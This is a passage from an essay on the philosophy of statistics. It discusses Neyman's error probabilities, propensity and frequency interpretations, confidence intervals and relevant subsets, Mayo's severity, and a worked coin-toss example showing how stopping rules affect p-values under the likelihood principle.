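Neyman often heard the objection that these error probabilities make sense only if someone repeats the same test many times. He replied that the tests can all be different. Suppose scientists in various fields test 1,000 true hypotheses, half with an error probability of 0.01 and half with 0.05. If the tests are independent, we should expect about 30 wrong rejections, or 3%. (Neyman cited the central limit theorem for this, but a law of large numbers is enough.) This answers the objection well, but like Peirce's answer about the card, it concerns a whole community of people, and a particular scientist can't tell from it whether her rejection is one of the 30.

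### Cramér's models and Hacking's set-ups

*A frequentist interpretation of probability for model-based inductive inference* (Spanos, 2011) quotes the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér, who held in 1946 that probability theory belongs "entirely to the conceptual sphere" and deals with abstract objects, but that we can use it to model certain phenomena. The probability of heads is then part of the model, and the observed share of heads is its counterpart in the world. The model is useful only if the two agree reasonably well. On this view we don't need to define probability as a frequency, but we may still want to know what about a coin makes one model of it better than another.

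In *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), Ian Hacking introduced the term "chance set-up" for the physical side of this. Spanos (2019), reviewing the book, quotes Hacking's definition of it as "a device or part of the world" on which someone might conduct trials, each with a single result from a class of possible results. One example in *Long run frequencies* (2016), the first chapter of the reissued book, is a coin and tossing device built to give heads about three-quarters of the time. Hacking pointed out that von Mises had attributed probability to a sequence, and Fisher to an imaginary population. He thought it more natural to call the frequency of heads a property of the coin and the device, and the frequency of accidents on a stretch of road a property of the road and its drivers.

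This is close to Popper's view that the tendency belongs to the whole arrangement. But Hacking called the property a long-run frequency and thought nobody had yet defined it adequately. In a later chapter, *The long run* (2016), he based his own definition of chance on a logic of support, meaning rules for how data support hypotheses. Spanos objects that Hacking still relied on von Mises's idea of the long run and that this undermines his account of frequentist inference.

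### Whether frequentists already believed in propensities

Fisher and Neyman did their main work decades before Popper's papers on propensities, so they could not have based it on a combination of von Mises's frequencies and Popper's propensities. Neyman's 1977 paper came after Popper's, but in it he still called his theory frequentist and traced the idea of a chance mechanism to Borel. Keuzenkamp (2000), in *Relative frequency and induction*, treats von Mises, Fisher, and Neyman and Pearson as the sources of three different frequentist theories, and discusses Popper separately. The claim that frequentists also relied on propensities is a later reconstruction of their work.

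The physicist D. M. Appleby, in *Facts, Values and Quanta*, thinks this was true even of von Mises, whom he calls "in fact a propensity theorist". Von Mises had written that the probability of a six is a physical property of a die, like its mass, and that for a pair of dice the probability is a property of the whole experiment.

Appleby also argues more generally that every frequentist tacitly uses some notion of propensity. If about half of 10,000 tosses of a British penny land heads, we expect about half of its next 10,000 tosses to land heads too, but the same record gives us no reason to expect this of an American coin. If half of a sample of actinium-228 decays within about six hours in London, we expect the same in Calcutta, but we don't expect it of radium-226, even in London. Someone who thought that a probability was just a frequency in any list of events would have no reason to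 treat these cases differently.

This is a good argument, but Appleby means less by "propensity" than Popper did. Appleby only requires that we tie a probability to something physical, such as a type of nucleus, when we decide which cases belong together. Even someone who thinks that probabilities express our knowledge can do this. In this sense Fisher was a propensity theorist when he wrote about causal conditions, and so was Neyman when he compared a die's frequencies to its weight. But Popper also wanted a tendency that exists on a single throw, and von Mises denied that a single throw has a probability.

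In *Four concepts of probability*, the philosopher Mario Bunge takes the stronger position that the probabilities scientists use are propensities, because an excited atom has a definite probability of decaying whether or not anyone is counting such atoms. Neyman could agree that the mechanism exists even when no one is counting, and still say that the probability describes the frequencies the mechanism would produce.

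Spanos (2017), in *Frequentist Probability*, accepts both the frequency and propensity interpretations but applies them to different models. A statistical model describes patterns in the data, and its probabilities are frequencies. A "substantive" model describes the real process, including its causes, and its probabilities can be propensities. For smoking and lung cancer, the statistical model can contain both the probability of cancer given smoking and the probability of smoking given cancer, while the substantive model contains only a tendency for smoking to cause cancer. Spanos thinks this distinction resolves Humphreys's paradox.

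The distinction is useful for people who analyse data, because a statistical model can fit well even if the causal story that suggested it is false. It describes Neyman's own practice less well. Mendel's laws predict the frequencies of different kinds of pea by making a claim about what each parent passes on, so the guessed mechanism both gives the causal story and predicts the frequencies.

### The strong law and the charge of circularity

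Spanos identifies the probability of an event with the limit of its relative frequency in a process that the statistical model describes. He justifies this by the strong law of large numbers. In the case of coin tosses, the law says that the frequency of heads converges with probability 1 to p, the probability of heads on each toss. Von Mises had to assume that frequencies converge, but Spanos can derive this convergence from the model.

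The British statistician Dennis Lindley objected that such definitions are circular, because the law itself is a statement about probability. The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach similarly argued that the law can't give probability an empirical meaning, because it contains the symbol P, which has no empirical meaning yet.

Spanos replies, following Alfréd Rényi, that the law is a theorem of pure mathematics. "With probability 1" means only that the exceptional sequences form a set of measure zero, where measure is a mathematical notion of size, like length or area. The proof assumes nothing about frequencies, so it isn't circular.

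This is correct, but the critics object to using the theorem to say what probability means. Von Mises had pointed out that the probabilities we start from determine which sets have measure zero. To predict that half of this coin's tosses will land heads, we need to know that its probability of heads is 0.5 and assume that its tosses won't form one of the exceptional sequences.

Spanos agrees that the theorem isn't enough by itself. He adds that we should treat the data as a "truly typical" result of the process in the model, and test that assumption. Suppose 20 tosses alternate between heads and tails. There are 184,756 ways to arrange 10 heads and 10 tails, and only two alternate, so the series looks atypical of independent tosses. Spanos argues that tests like this rely only on counting.

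But any other arrangement is also one of 184,756. We find the alternating series suspicious because we assume that independent tosses would make all the arrangements equally probable, and because we don't expect a result to fall in such a small set if we picked out the set in advance. The second reason is Cournot's principle, which Kolmogorov and Popper also relied on in some form.

Spanos also appeals to the theory of algorithmic complexity, in which a sequence counts as random if no program much shorter than the sequence can print it. This definition doesn't mention probability, but it suits only fair coins. We can compress a long series of tosses of a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads to about 88% of its length, so we need the number 0.7 to recognise that series as typical.

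Spanos therefore doesn't escape the charge of circularity if he is offering a definition of probability. He could avoid it by following Cramér, leaving probability undefined within the model, and using Cournot's principle to test the model against data. This would be enough for statistical practice, but he would no longer be explaining probability in terms of frequency.

He also does not solve the problem of single events, although he claims that it disappears once we have a statistical model. The model assigns the number p to heads on the next toss, but if p means a limiting frequency, it describes an endless series of tosses and not the next one.

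The strong law also plays no part in calculations like the one for our 20 tosses, because, as Spanos himself stresses, it applies only in the limit. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, a general inequality shows only that the share of heads has a probability of at most 0.27 of being 0.1 or more away from one half. From the full model we can calculate that this probability is about 0.057. (Spanos gives 0.0455, which comes from approximating the distribution by a normal curve.)

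### Which improbable results count

Appleby shows that we need judgement to apply any principle about small probabilities. If a coin lands heads 24 times in a row, we conclude that it isn't fair, because a fair coin would do this only about once in 17 million attempts. If Alice buys one ticket in a fair lottery with 2²⁴ tickets, she has the same probability of winning. Yet if she wins, we don't usually conclude that someone rigged the lottery, though we might if we knew that the organiser was her best friend.

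Appleby also invents a result called "heils". A toss is heils if it matches the corresponding binary digit of π, with heads for 1 and tails for 0. For a fair coin, 24 heils in a row are as improbable as 24 heads in a row. But we would normally treat the heils as a coincidence, because we can imagine how a coin might favour heads, but not how it might follow the digits of π. We would no longer treat them as a coincidence if the coin were magnetic and we found an electromagnet nearby that switched on and off according to those digits.

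Neyman's theory lets us use this kind of knowledge, because we have to specify the alternatives before we choose a test. If the alternative is a coin that favours heads, 24 heads are much more probable than they would be with a fair coin, but 24 tails aren't. The theory doesn't supply the alternatives, so we choose them using what we already know about coins, magnets and lottery organisers, which Keynes would have counted as part of the evidence.

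### Treating the world as if it followed the model

In *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, the statistician Christian Hennig (2020) gives up the idea that a statistical model has to be true, and calls this view "frequentism-as-model". We treat a coin's tosses as if an endlessly repeatable process produced them, without believing that it really does. We can describe this imagined process using frequencies or propensities, and Hennig thinks neither description gives us a better way to find out whether such probabilities exist.

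He also gives a reason to be cautious about Neyman's first step, the observation of stable frequencies. In 1973 Terrence Fine proved that, under suitable definitions, a finite sequence that looks random will also look as if its frequencies are settling down, whatever would happen if the sequence continued. Apparent stability may therefore reflect which sequences we call random, and is weak evidence that a limit exists.

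For Hennig, a test shows only whether the data are compatible with a model in a particular respect. If we get 12 heads in 20 tosses, we don't reject "the coin is fair", but 12 heads are also compatible with a probability of 0.6 or 0.7. If the heads and tails come in matching pairs, they are also compatible with the machine that tosses in pairs. We could look for such patterns with further tests, but each test brings a risk of error. If we run 30 independent tests on a correct model, each with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that at least one rejects it is about 79%.

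Hennig's view is the easiest to defend in most applied work, since hardly anyone believes that people's heights follow a normal curve exactly. But it weakens what Neyman offered, a way to control how often we actually make mistakes. The 0.021 is a fact about the model, and it predicts our mistakes only to the extent that real coins behave like the model. We have good reason to expect this of coins and of experiments in which people really assigned the treatments at random, but much less reason to expect it of a country's economic history, which happens only once.

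## Confidence intervals and the single data set

The coin test dealt with a single hypothesis, but statisticians more often want to estimate an unknown number and say how accurate the estimate is. In the early 1930s Neyman found a way to do this without a prior. According to Krzysko (2024), in *Topicality of the scientific achievements of Jerzy Spława-Neyman (1894–1981)*, a 1932 paper by his assistant Wacław Pytkowski inspired him.

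### Neyman's construction

Vos and Holbert (2022), in *Frequentist statistical inference without repeated sampling*, give a card example that helps explain the method. A pack has 52 cards, an unknown number of which have a heart on the front. We shuffle the pack thoroughly and deal five cards, two of which have hearts. What can we conclude about the pack?

To construct a 90% confidence interval, we take each possible pack and discard the numbers of hearts that would be extreme for it. A number is too high if fewer than 5% of hands from that pack have that many hearts or more, and too low if fewer than 5% have that many or fewer. For each pack, the numbers we keep have a total probability of at least 0.9.

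| Hearts in the pack | Hearts in the hand that we keep | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 or 1 | 0.958 |
| 5 | 0 to 2 | 0.996 |
| 13 | 0 to 3 | 0.989 |
| 26 | 1 to 4 | 0.949 |
| 41 | 2 to 5 | 0.995 |
| 42 | 3 to 5 | 0.957 |

The totals exceed 0.9 because the number of hearts in a hand is always a whole number. For a continuous measurement, we can make the total exactly 0.9.

We then find the packs that are compatible with our hand, meaning those for which we kept a result of two hearts. These are all the packs with 5 to 41 hearts, so the interval runs from 5 to 41. It is very wide because five cards are little evidence about a pack of 52.

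Suppose the pack has 13 hearts. The interval will contain 13 whenever the hand has three hearts or fewer, as about 99% of hands do. The same reasoning works for any other pack, so the coverage is at least 90% however many hearts there are.

In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, Neyman (1937) asked whether, if the limits of a 90% confidence interval turn out to be 1 and 2, there is a 90% probability that the parameter lies between them. He answered that there obviously isn't, because the parameter is a constant, so the probability that it lies between 1 and 2 is either 0 or 1. He accepted that Jeffreys's theory allowed such probabilities, and he thought that several theories of probability could be legitimate, as several geometries are.

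### Von Mises's urns

In the lecture he published in 1941, von Mises analysed estimation using four collectives. Given a large supply of urns, each with its own value of θ, drawing a number x repeatedly from the same urn produces the first collective. Picking urns at random produces the second, in which the distribution of θ is the prior. If each trial consists of picking an urn and then drawing from it, the resulting pairs of θ and x form the third. Keeping only the pairs with a particular value of x gives the fourth, in which the distribution of θ is the posterior.

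Bayes's theorem gives the posterior, but only if we know the prior. We don't need the prior to predict how often 90% confidence intervals will contain θ across all the pairs together. For each urn, 90% of the draws give an interval that contains that urn's θ. The percentage for all the urns is an average of these percentages, weighted by how often we pick each urn, so it is 90% whatever the weights are.

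Von Mises concluded that confidence intervals and Bayesian methods don't contradict each other and that both use probability in the same sense, as a frequency in a collective. He thought many statisticians' hostility to Bayes's theorem was unfounded, though he didn't include Neyman among those statisticians. With plenty of data, the two methods give nearly the same answer. If 50 of 100 draws from an urn are white, both give a range of about 0.42 to 0.58 for the proportion of white balls, unless the prior is very uneven.

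Von Mises disagreed with Neyman's claim that the parameter is a constant, and he saw no way to use confidence limits without a population of urns. But they don't require one. If we always draw from the same urn, 90% of our intervals will still contain its θ, and the collective of draws from that urn is enough to support this claim. Von Mises came close to admitting this in a footnote. Wald had pointed out to him after the lecture that the result holds however we pick the urns, even if the values of θ don't form a collective. But von Mises was right that a frequentist who wants a probability for θ, given the observed x, needs a collective in which θ varies.

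He gave an example in which confidence limits are of little use. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and θ, and we know that θ is less than 1. For any θ, there is a 90% probability that x is more than a tenth of θ. When it is, θ lies between x and 10x, so these are 90% confidence limits. If x is 0.02, the limits are 0.02 and 0.2. But if x is 0.1 or more, the upper limit is at least 1, so the interval adds nothing to what we already knew. In that case θ is certain to lie between x and 10x, although the confidence level is still 90%.

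All the errors occur when x is small. If θ is 0.5, for instance, x will be at least 0.1 in 80% of draws, and the interval will be right every time. In the other 20%, the interval will be right only when x is above 0.05, which happens half the time. The interval is therefore right in 90% of all draws.

Bayes's theorem does use the x we observed, but here the result depends heavily on the prior. When x is 0.02, the probability that θ lies between 0.02 and 0.2 is about 0.59 if all values of θ were equally probable at the start, but only about 0.18 if the prior was proportional to θ.

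### Two observations

The gap between coverage and a particular data set is even clearer in another example. Suppose we take two observations, each equally likely to fall anywhere within half a unit of θ, and use the interval between them. The interval contains θ if one observation is below θ and the other is above it, so its coverage is 50%.

Suppose the observations are 3.0 and 3.8. Since θ can't be more than half a unit from either, it must lie between 3.3 and 3.5, and the interval is certain to contain it. This happens whenever the observations are more than half a unit apart.

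If the observations are 3.0 and 3.1, θ could be anywhere from 2.6 to 3.5, and the interval takes up only a small part of that range. In general, consider all the pairs with the same gap d, where d is less than 1/2. The lower observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length 1 − d, and the interval contains θ for a part of that range with length d. The proportion of these intervals that contain θ is therefore

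d / (1 − d),

which is 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, when the gap is 0.1.

A quarter of all pairs are more than half a unit apart, and their intervals always contain the true value. A third of the other intervals contain it too, which adds another quarter and brings the coverage to 50%.

Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, discuss a similar example with whole numbers. Each observation is θ − 1, θ or θ + 1, with equal probability, and the interval between two observations has coverage 7/9. If we observe 3 and 5, θ must be 4. If we observe 3 twice, the interval is just the number 3, and such intervals contain θ only a third of the time. The gap between the observations defines what statisticians, following Fisher, call a relevant subset. This is a part of the possible data, recognisable without knowing θ, in which the coverage is always higher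 than the overall figure or always lower.

We can construct a better interval by taking the gap into account and using the middle half of the possible values of θ. For observations of 3.0 and 3.8 this gives 3.35 to 3.45, and for 3.0 and 3.1 it gives 2.825 to 3.275. This interval has 50% coverage for every gap, and its average length is 1/3, the same as the original interval's. Coverage and average length alone therefore give no reason to prefer either method, but after seeing the data, nobody would choose the original.

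### Inductive behaviour and inductive inference

Neyman called his approach "inductive behaviour". The statistician observes the data, calculates the limits and states that the parameter lies between them. The confidence level is the proportion of such statements that will be true, not a measure of how strongly to believe any one of them. Neyman could say that the statistician in the two-observation example chose a poor rule. But to explain why the rule is poor, he would have to consider how it performs on pairs with the same gap as the observed one, which the average over all pairs doesn't show.

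Fisher wanted statisticians to draw inferences from the data they actually had. According to Pawitan and colleagues, he objected to interpreting a significance level as a frequency in repeated samples from the same population. He also held that a probability is meaningful only if there is no relevant subset, a condition that the 50% in our example fails.

In some cases, Fisher was willing to assign a probability to a conclusion about an unknown value from a single data set, but Neyman was not. Suppose the errors of a measurement follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the result is 10. Such measurements are too high by more than 1.645 only 5% of the time. For Neyman, this means that the rule "the true value is above the measurement minus 1.645" is right 95% of the time. Fisher thought that, given this measurement, there is a 95% probability that the true value is above 8.355.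 He called this a fiducial probability, and required that it use all the information in the data about the unknown value.

Pawitan and colleagues try to justify Fisher's condition with a betting argument. Suppose the observations are 3.0 and 3.8, and someone who ignores the gap between them sells, for 50p, a ticket that pays £1 if the interval from 3.0 to 3.8 contains θ. Anyone could buy the ticket and resell it for £1 to people who have noticed the gap. Pawitan and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, a confidence level that uses the whole likelihood leaves no relevant subset to exploit. They acknowledge that in some problems we could take more than one feature of the data into account, and that the coverage may depend on which we choose.

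They assume that when the gap is 0.1, well-informed people will set the price by the coverage among pairs with that gap. This is sensible, but it means using a frequency as the betting price for one particular interval, and Neyman gave no reason to do so.

### Severity

In *Frequentist statistics as a theory of inductive inference* (2006), the philosopher Deborah Mayo and the statistician David Cox try to use Neyman's error probabilities for the kind of inference that Fisher wanted. In their example, several well-calibrated scales show almost no change in someone's weight over some period, so we conclude that the person has gained hardly any weight. Mayo and Cox think this conclusion is justified because scales this good would very probably have shown a gain if there had been one. People who always reason this way will also seldom be wrong, but Mayo and Cox don't think that is what justifies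 the conclusion.

In Mayo's terms, a claim has passed a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. Suppose the measured gain is 0.2 kg, and the errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. If the true gain were 1 kg, the probability of measuring more than 0.2 kg would be about 0.95. The claim that the gain is less than 1 kg therefore passes with a severity of about 0.95, but the claim that it is less than 0.3 kg passes with a severity of only 0.58. Spanos, who has developed this account with Mayo, distinguishes what we calculate before seeing the data from what we calculate afterwards. The power of a test describes what it can detect in general, while severity also depends on the result.

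Severity works better than a fixed confidence level in von Mises's example. If x is 0.15, the 90% interval is useless. But if θ were 0.5, x would be above 0.15 in 70% of draws, so the claim that θ is below 0.5 passes with a severity of 0.7.

Mayo and Cox also explain why it matters how an investigator found a result. Suppose someone runs 20 independent tests and reports only the most impressive result, which has a p-value of 0.05. If none of the 20 effects is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will look this impressive. Mayo and Cox object that people who do this will often be wrong, and also that the result is weak evidence in this particular case, because the search would probably have produced something similar even if no effect were real.

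They contrast this with searching a database for someone whose DNA matches a criminal's. Any particular innocent person is very unlikely to match, and each failed match practically eliminates another suspect. A long search therefore strengthens the evidence against the person who finally matches.

I find the account persuasive for the scales, but it leaves two difficulties. Mayo and Cox say that the long-run calculations must be as relevant as possible to the case in hand, but they don't discuss how to achieve this, and call the difficulties "more technical than conceptual". But in the two-observation example, the confidence level depends on whether we calculate with all pairs or only with those that have the same gap.

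The other difficulty is that a claim can pass with high severity and still be improbable. If x is 0.02 in von Mises's example, the claim that θ is below 0.2 passes with a severity of 0.9. But if someone picked the urns so that the prior was proportional to θ, the claim is true for only 18% of the draws in which x is 0.02. Mayo and Cox could reply that severity measures how well the data have tested a claim, not how often such claims are true. This reply is consistent, but someone who knows how the urns were picked and has to bet on θ should use the 18%.

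### A single random sample

Vos and Holbert agree with critics that imagined repetitions are a poor way to interpret a particular study. In their example, researchers running a clinical trial randomly assign 60 patients to two treatments, 30 to each, and 25 patients do well on one and 17 on the other. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, which compares the odds of doing well on the two treatments, runs from 1.01 to 16.0. Nobody could repeat this trial with the same patients, because the treatments have changed them.

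Vos and Holbert replace the long run with an urn that has a ball for every possible sample. Each ball carries the interval we would calculate from that sample, and at least 95% of the balls carry an interval that contains the true odds ratio. The trial amounts to drawing one ball at random. On this view a probability is a proportion of equally likely samples, as in the classical theory, and the random assignment makes the samples equally likely.

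They also endorse another interpretation, from Fisher. The interval from 1.01 to 16.0 contains the odds ratios for which 25 of the 42 successes occurring on the first treatment would not be among the most extreme 5% of results. This interpretation describes the result we have, without referring to any repetition.

Vos and Holbert have shown that frequentists can explain what a confidence level is without an endless series of trials. But their explanation doesn't settle which proportion to use for the two observations. Half of all possible pairs give an interval that contains θ, but only 11% of the pairs with a gap of 0.1 do, and the pair we drew belongs to both groups.

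### From a frequency to a degree of belief

Frequentists could also keep interpreting coverage as a frequency and add a separate rule for direct inference, the step from a known frequency or chance to a degree of belief about a particular case. *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* (Williamson, 2022) compares two such rules.

One is the Principal Principle, which the American philosopher David Lewis published in 1980. If we know that an event has chance x at a certain time, and have no information that overrides this, we should believe to degree x that it will happen. Lewis specified that facts about the world up to that time don't override the chance, but left open what else might. Before we take our two observations, the chance that the interval between them will contain θ is 0.5, so that should be our degree of belief. Seeing them gives us later information, and the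 principle no longer commits us to 0.5.

The other rule comes from Reichenbach and uses the frequency in the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Williamson applies a version of it to confidence intervals. If 90% of similar samples give an interval that contains the true value, we should believe to degree 0.9 that ours does, unless we have more relevant evidence, which may come from the sample itself. The gap between our two observations is such evidence, so we should be certain that the interval contains θ if the gap is 0.8, but believe it only to degree 0.11 if the gap is 0.1. We can't narrow the class further, to pairs that are exactly 3.0 and 3.1, because the proportion of intervals in that class that contain θ is either 0 or 1 and we don't know which.

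This seems the best answer to the question Neyman declined to address. But Williamson argues that neither rule fits the standard Bayesian view, on which all our degrees of belief come from a single prior. Suppose that 17% of 21-year-olds will get a cough in the next year, as will 97% of those with tuberculosis. If we know only that a man is 21, Reichenbach's rule gives a probability of 0.17 that he will get a cough. If we learn that he has tuberculosis, it gives 0.97. If we learn that he doesn't, it apparently still gives 0.17, since we have no separate figure for people without the disease. But the probability we started with must be a weighted average of the other two, which is possible only if the probability that he has tuberculosis is zero.

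The obvious reply is that people without tuberculosis must get coughs less than 17% of the time, since 17% is the average for everyone. Williamson objects that this would make it too easy to undermine a direct inference. We would only have to learn that the man lacks some unspecified factor that makes coughs more common, which is almost bound to be true. This objection is less damaging if we don't insist on exact numbers. A Keynesian could say that the probability is now somewhat below 0.17, and that the evidence doesn't determine how far below.

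The problem for the Principal Principle is harder to dismiss. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.7, and on weak evidence we believe to degree 0.3 that a patient's cancer will return. We then learn that either both will happen or neither will. Since 0.7 and 0.3 add to 1, the probability calculus makes "both" and "neither" equally probable, so the probability of rain drops to 0.5. Williamson thinks it should stay above 0.5, because a known chance is much better evidence than a vague opinion. In Keynes's terms, the argument for rain has more weight, but weight is not part of the calculus.

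Williamson lets each body of evidence have its own probability function, instead of deriving them all from one prior. This removes the contradictions, but his method has a strange consequence. If 17 out of a hundred 21-year-olds in a sample get a cough, the 95% confidence interval for the true frequency is roughly 0.10 to 0.24. His version of the maximum entropy principle then selects the value in the interval closest to 1/2, so we should believe to degree 0.24, not 0.17, that another 21-year-old will get a cough. The confidence level, and therefore the width of the interval, also depends on what is at stake for the person making the inference, so two people with the same data could rationally hold different degrees of belief because one has more at stake.

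## Twenty coin tosses under the three interpretations

Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and gets 14 heads and 6 tails, with a tail on the last toss. We assume the tosses are independent and each has the same unknown probability θ of landing heads. For any given θ, the probability of this exact sequence is θ¹⁴(1−θ)⁶ under all three interpretations. The interpretations differ on what θ is and on whether "this coin favours heads" can have a probability.

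### Logical probability

The simplest calculation starts, like Laplace's rule of succession, by treating all values of θ from 0 to 1 as equally probable. Bayes's theorem then weights each value by θ¹⁴(1−θ)⁶. The probability that the coin favours heads is the share of the total weight that lies above 1/2:

∫θ¹⁴(1−θ)⁶dθ (from 1/2 to 1) / ∫θ¹⁴(1−θ)⁶dθ (from 0 to 1) ≈ 0.96.

By a standard identity, the share below 1/2 equals the probability of at least 15 heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin, which is 82,160/2,097,152, or about 0.04.

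Jeffreys's test of an exact value instead gives fairness a prior of 1/2 and, in its simplest form, spreads the other half evenly over the remaining values of θ. If the coin is fair, the probability of 14 heads in 20 tosses is 38,760/1,048,576, or about 0.037. If it isn't, the average probability is 1/21, or about 0.048, because an even spread over θ makes every number of heads from 0 to 20 equally probable. The posterior probability that the coin is fair is therefore

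0.037 / (0.037 + 0.048) ≈ 0.44.

*On the relation between likelihood ratios and p-values for testing success probabilities* (2024) gives the general formula for this comparison. The result is the same whether we record the whole sequence or only the number of heads, because the number of possible orders multiplies both probabilities and cancels.

The 0.96 and the 0.44 come from different priors, so they don't conflict. Under the second prior, the coin is fair with probability 0.44, favours heads with probability 0.54 and favours tails with probability 0.02. If we then learned that it wasn't fair, the probability that it favours heads would rise to 0.96.

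But the 0.44 is sensitive to how we spread the second half of the prior. If the only alternatives to fairness are coins that favour heads, it drops to 0.29. If we use Jeffreys's rule for an unknown chance, which favours values near 0 and 1, it rises to 0.52. The same 14 heads can therefore be slight evidence for fairness or clear evidence against it.

Both calculations also assume that the tosses are independent. They would give the same answers if all 14 heads had come before the 6 tails, although anyone who saw that would suspect that something had changed after the fourteenth toss. Hennig points out that if a prior assigns equal probability to every order of the same results, then the order can never affect the conclusions, however strange it looks.

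### Why Keynes might have given no number

Keynes would have objected to the even spread over θ. Laplace had justified it by saying that the probability of heads is unknown, so we should consider every value it might have. Keynes argued that if we know nothing about the coin, we don't know the probabilities of those values either, so we need probabilities for those probabilities, and so on without end. Laplace stopped this regress at the second stage by applying the principle of indifference there, and gave no reason for stopping there rather than at the first.

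Keynes also thought the method produced far too much confidence for the little information it used. Karl Pearson had applied it to a sample of 100 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. He concluded that the percentage with the disease in a second sample of 100 was as likely as not to fall between 7.85 and 13.71. Keynes complained that the calculation required no knowledge of how the samples were chosen or how alike the people were.

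A coin is a more favourable case than a disease. Keynes accepted that if we knew our material was like a game of chance, we could infer chances from frequencies about as confidently as we infer frequencies from chances. But we also know that most coins are very nearly fair. If that knowledge is worth as much as 1,000 earlier tosses of this coin, 500 of them heads, the 14 heads raise the probability that it favours heads only from 0.50 to about 0.60. If someone has just bent the coin, that knowledge may be worth very little. Keynes's theory gives no way to convert such knowledge into an exact number of imaginary tosses. He could still say that the 14 heads make a bias towards heads more probable than it was before, and that the argument now has more weight.

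### Frequency

For von Mises, θ is the limiting frequency of heads in an endless series of tosses. "This coin is fair" has no such frequency, so frequentists usually ask how often a fair coin would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This is the p-value. For 14 or more heads in 20 tosses it is

60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.058.

Now suppose that the person had planned to keep tossing until the sixth tail, which happened to come on the twentieth toss. A more extreme result would then have been a longer series, not a larger number of heads in 20 tosses. To need at least 20 tosses, a coin must give no more than five tails in the first 19. A fair coin does this with probability

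16,664 / 524,288 ≈ 0.032.

At the usual 5% threshold, we would reject "the coin is fair" under the second plan but not under the first. Phenomenal World's *Can you bias a coin?* uses the same 14 heads and 6 tails and also gets opposite verdicts for the two plans, but with two-sided tests, which also count results that are extreme in the other direction. This difference depends on which results count as extreme. If we make the test two-sided by doubling the p-values, they become 0.115 and 0.064, and we wouldn't reject fairness under either plan.

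If the coin is fair, the observed sequence has a probability of 1/1,048,576 under both plans. The plan affects only which other results were possible, and a p-value includes the probabilities of some of them.

### The likelihood principle

In the logical calculation the plan drops out. If the person planned 20 tosses, the 14 heads and 6 tails could have come in 38,760 orders. If tossing was to stop at the sixth tail, the last toss had to be a tail, which leaves 11,628 orders. The likelihoods are therefore

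38,760 × θ¹⁴(1−θ)⁶ and 11,628 × θ¹⁴(1−θ)⁶.

Bayes's theorem divides the likelihood at each value of θ by an average of the likelihood over all values, so the constant in front cancels. The answers are 0.96 and 0.44 under either plan.

The likelihood principle requires this. As Berger and Wolpert (1988) state it, all the information an experiment gives about θ is in the likelihood function, and two likelihood functions carry the same information if one is a constant multiple of the other. Their example has nine heads and three tails, for which the p-values under the two plans are about 0.07 and 0.03. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) still uses this example, and adds that the best-fitting value of θ is the same under both plans. For our coin it is 14/20, or 0.7.

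The American statistician Allan Birnbaum offered a proof of the principle in 1962, using assumptions that many frequentists accept. Suppose we toss a second, fair coin to decide which of the two plans to follow. Birnbaum's first assumption is that once we know which plan we followed, it doesn't matter that we might have followed the other. The second is that we can discard any detail of the result whose probability doesn't depend on θ. If all we know is that we got 14 heads and 6 tails, the probability that we followed the 20-toss plan is 38,760/50,388, or about 0.77, whatever θ is. So the second assumption lets us discard which plan we followed, and together with the first it implies that the result must mean the same under both plans.

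Mayo rejects this proof in *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013). Mayo argues that discarding the plan makes sense only if we judge the result by how often it would occur in the combined experiment, but the first assumption tells us to judge it by the plan we actually followed, and a frequentist can't do both at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites newer defences of the proof, so the dispute continues. Berger and Wolpert report that Birnbaum himself eventually came close to rejecting the principle.

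The plan sometimes affects a Bayesian's inference too. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) describes two such cases. One is a stopping rule that carries information about θ beyond what is in the data. If the person who bent the coin knows its bias, and would choose the sixth-tail plan only for a coin that favours heads, the choice of plan is evidence that the coin favours heads. The other is a prior that depends on the design of the experiment, as Jeffreys's does.

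### The case for ignoring the plan

Films of the two experiments would show the same tosses in the same order. A plan is in the experimenter's head and does not affect how the coin lands.

Berger and Wolpert use a story to show where the alternative leads. A scientist takes 100 measurements to test whether a quantity is zero, and the average is 2 standard errors from zero. This is significant at the 5% level if the scientist was always going to stop at 100. But if the scientist would have taken another 100 measurements after a disappointing first batch, there were two chances to reject. Keeping the overall rate of false rejections at 5% then requires a threshold of 2.18 standard errors, so the result isn't significant. The scientist takes the second batch, and the average is now 2.2 standard errors from zero. A statistician asks what would have happened if this result had also fallen short.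 The scientist says that it depended on whether a grant was renewed, so whether the 200 completed measurements are significant depends on the funding committee's decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which a student tastes six cups of tea and gets only the last one wrong. A researcher who planned six cups can't reject the hypothesis that the student was guessing. Another researcher, who would have stopped early if she had felt hungry, can reject it, even though she never felt hungry.

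A frequentist has a good answer to the second story. Hunger has nothing to do with tea, so she can calculate error rates only among experiments that reached six cups, just as we could calculate coverage only among pairs of observations with the same gap. But this doesn't help with the sixth-tail plan. Under that plan, every series that ends on the twentieth toss has exactly 14 heads, so the number of heads among those series can't be used to test the coin.

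### The case for counting it

Frequentists reply that a researcher who can choose when to stop can guarantee a misleading result. In *Who is allowed to cheat?* (2013), Mayo discusses a researcher who keeps taking measurements until their average is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true value is zero, this happens 5% of the time with a fixed number of measurements, but under this stopping rule it is certain to happen eventually, by the law of the iterated logarithm. Mayo holds that the researcher must report the error rate of the procedure actually used, and that reporting 5% would be cheating.

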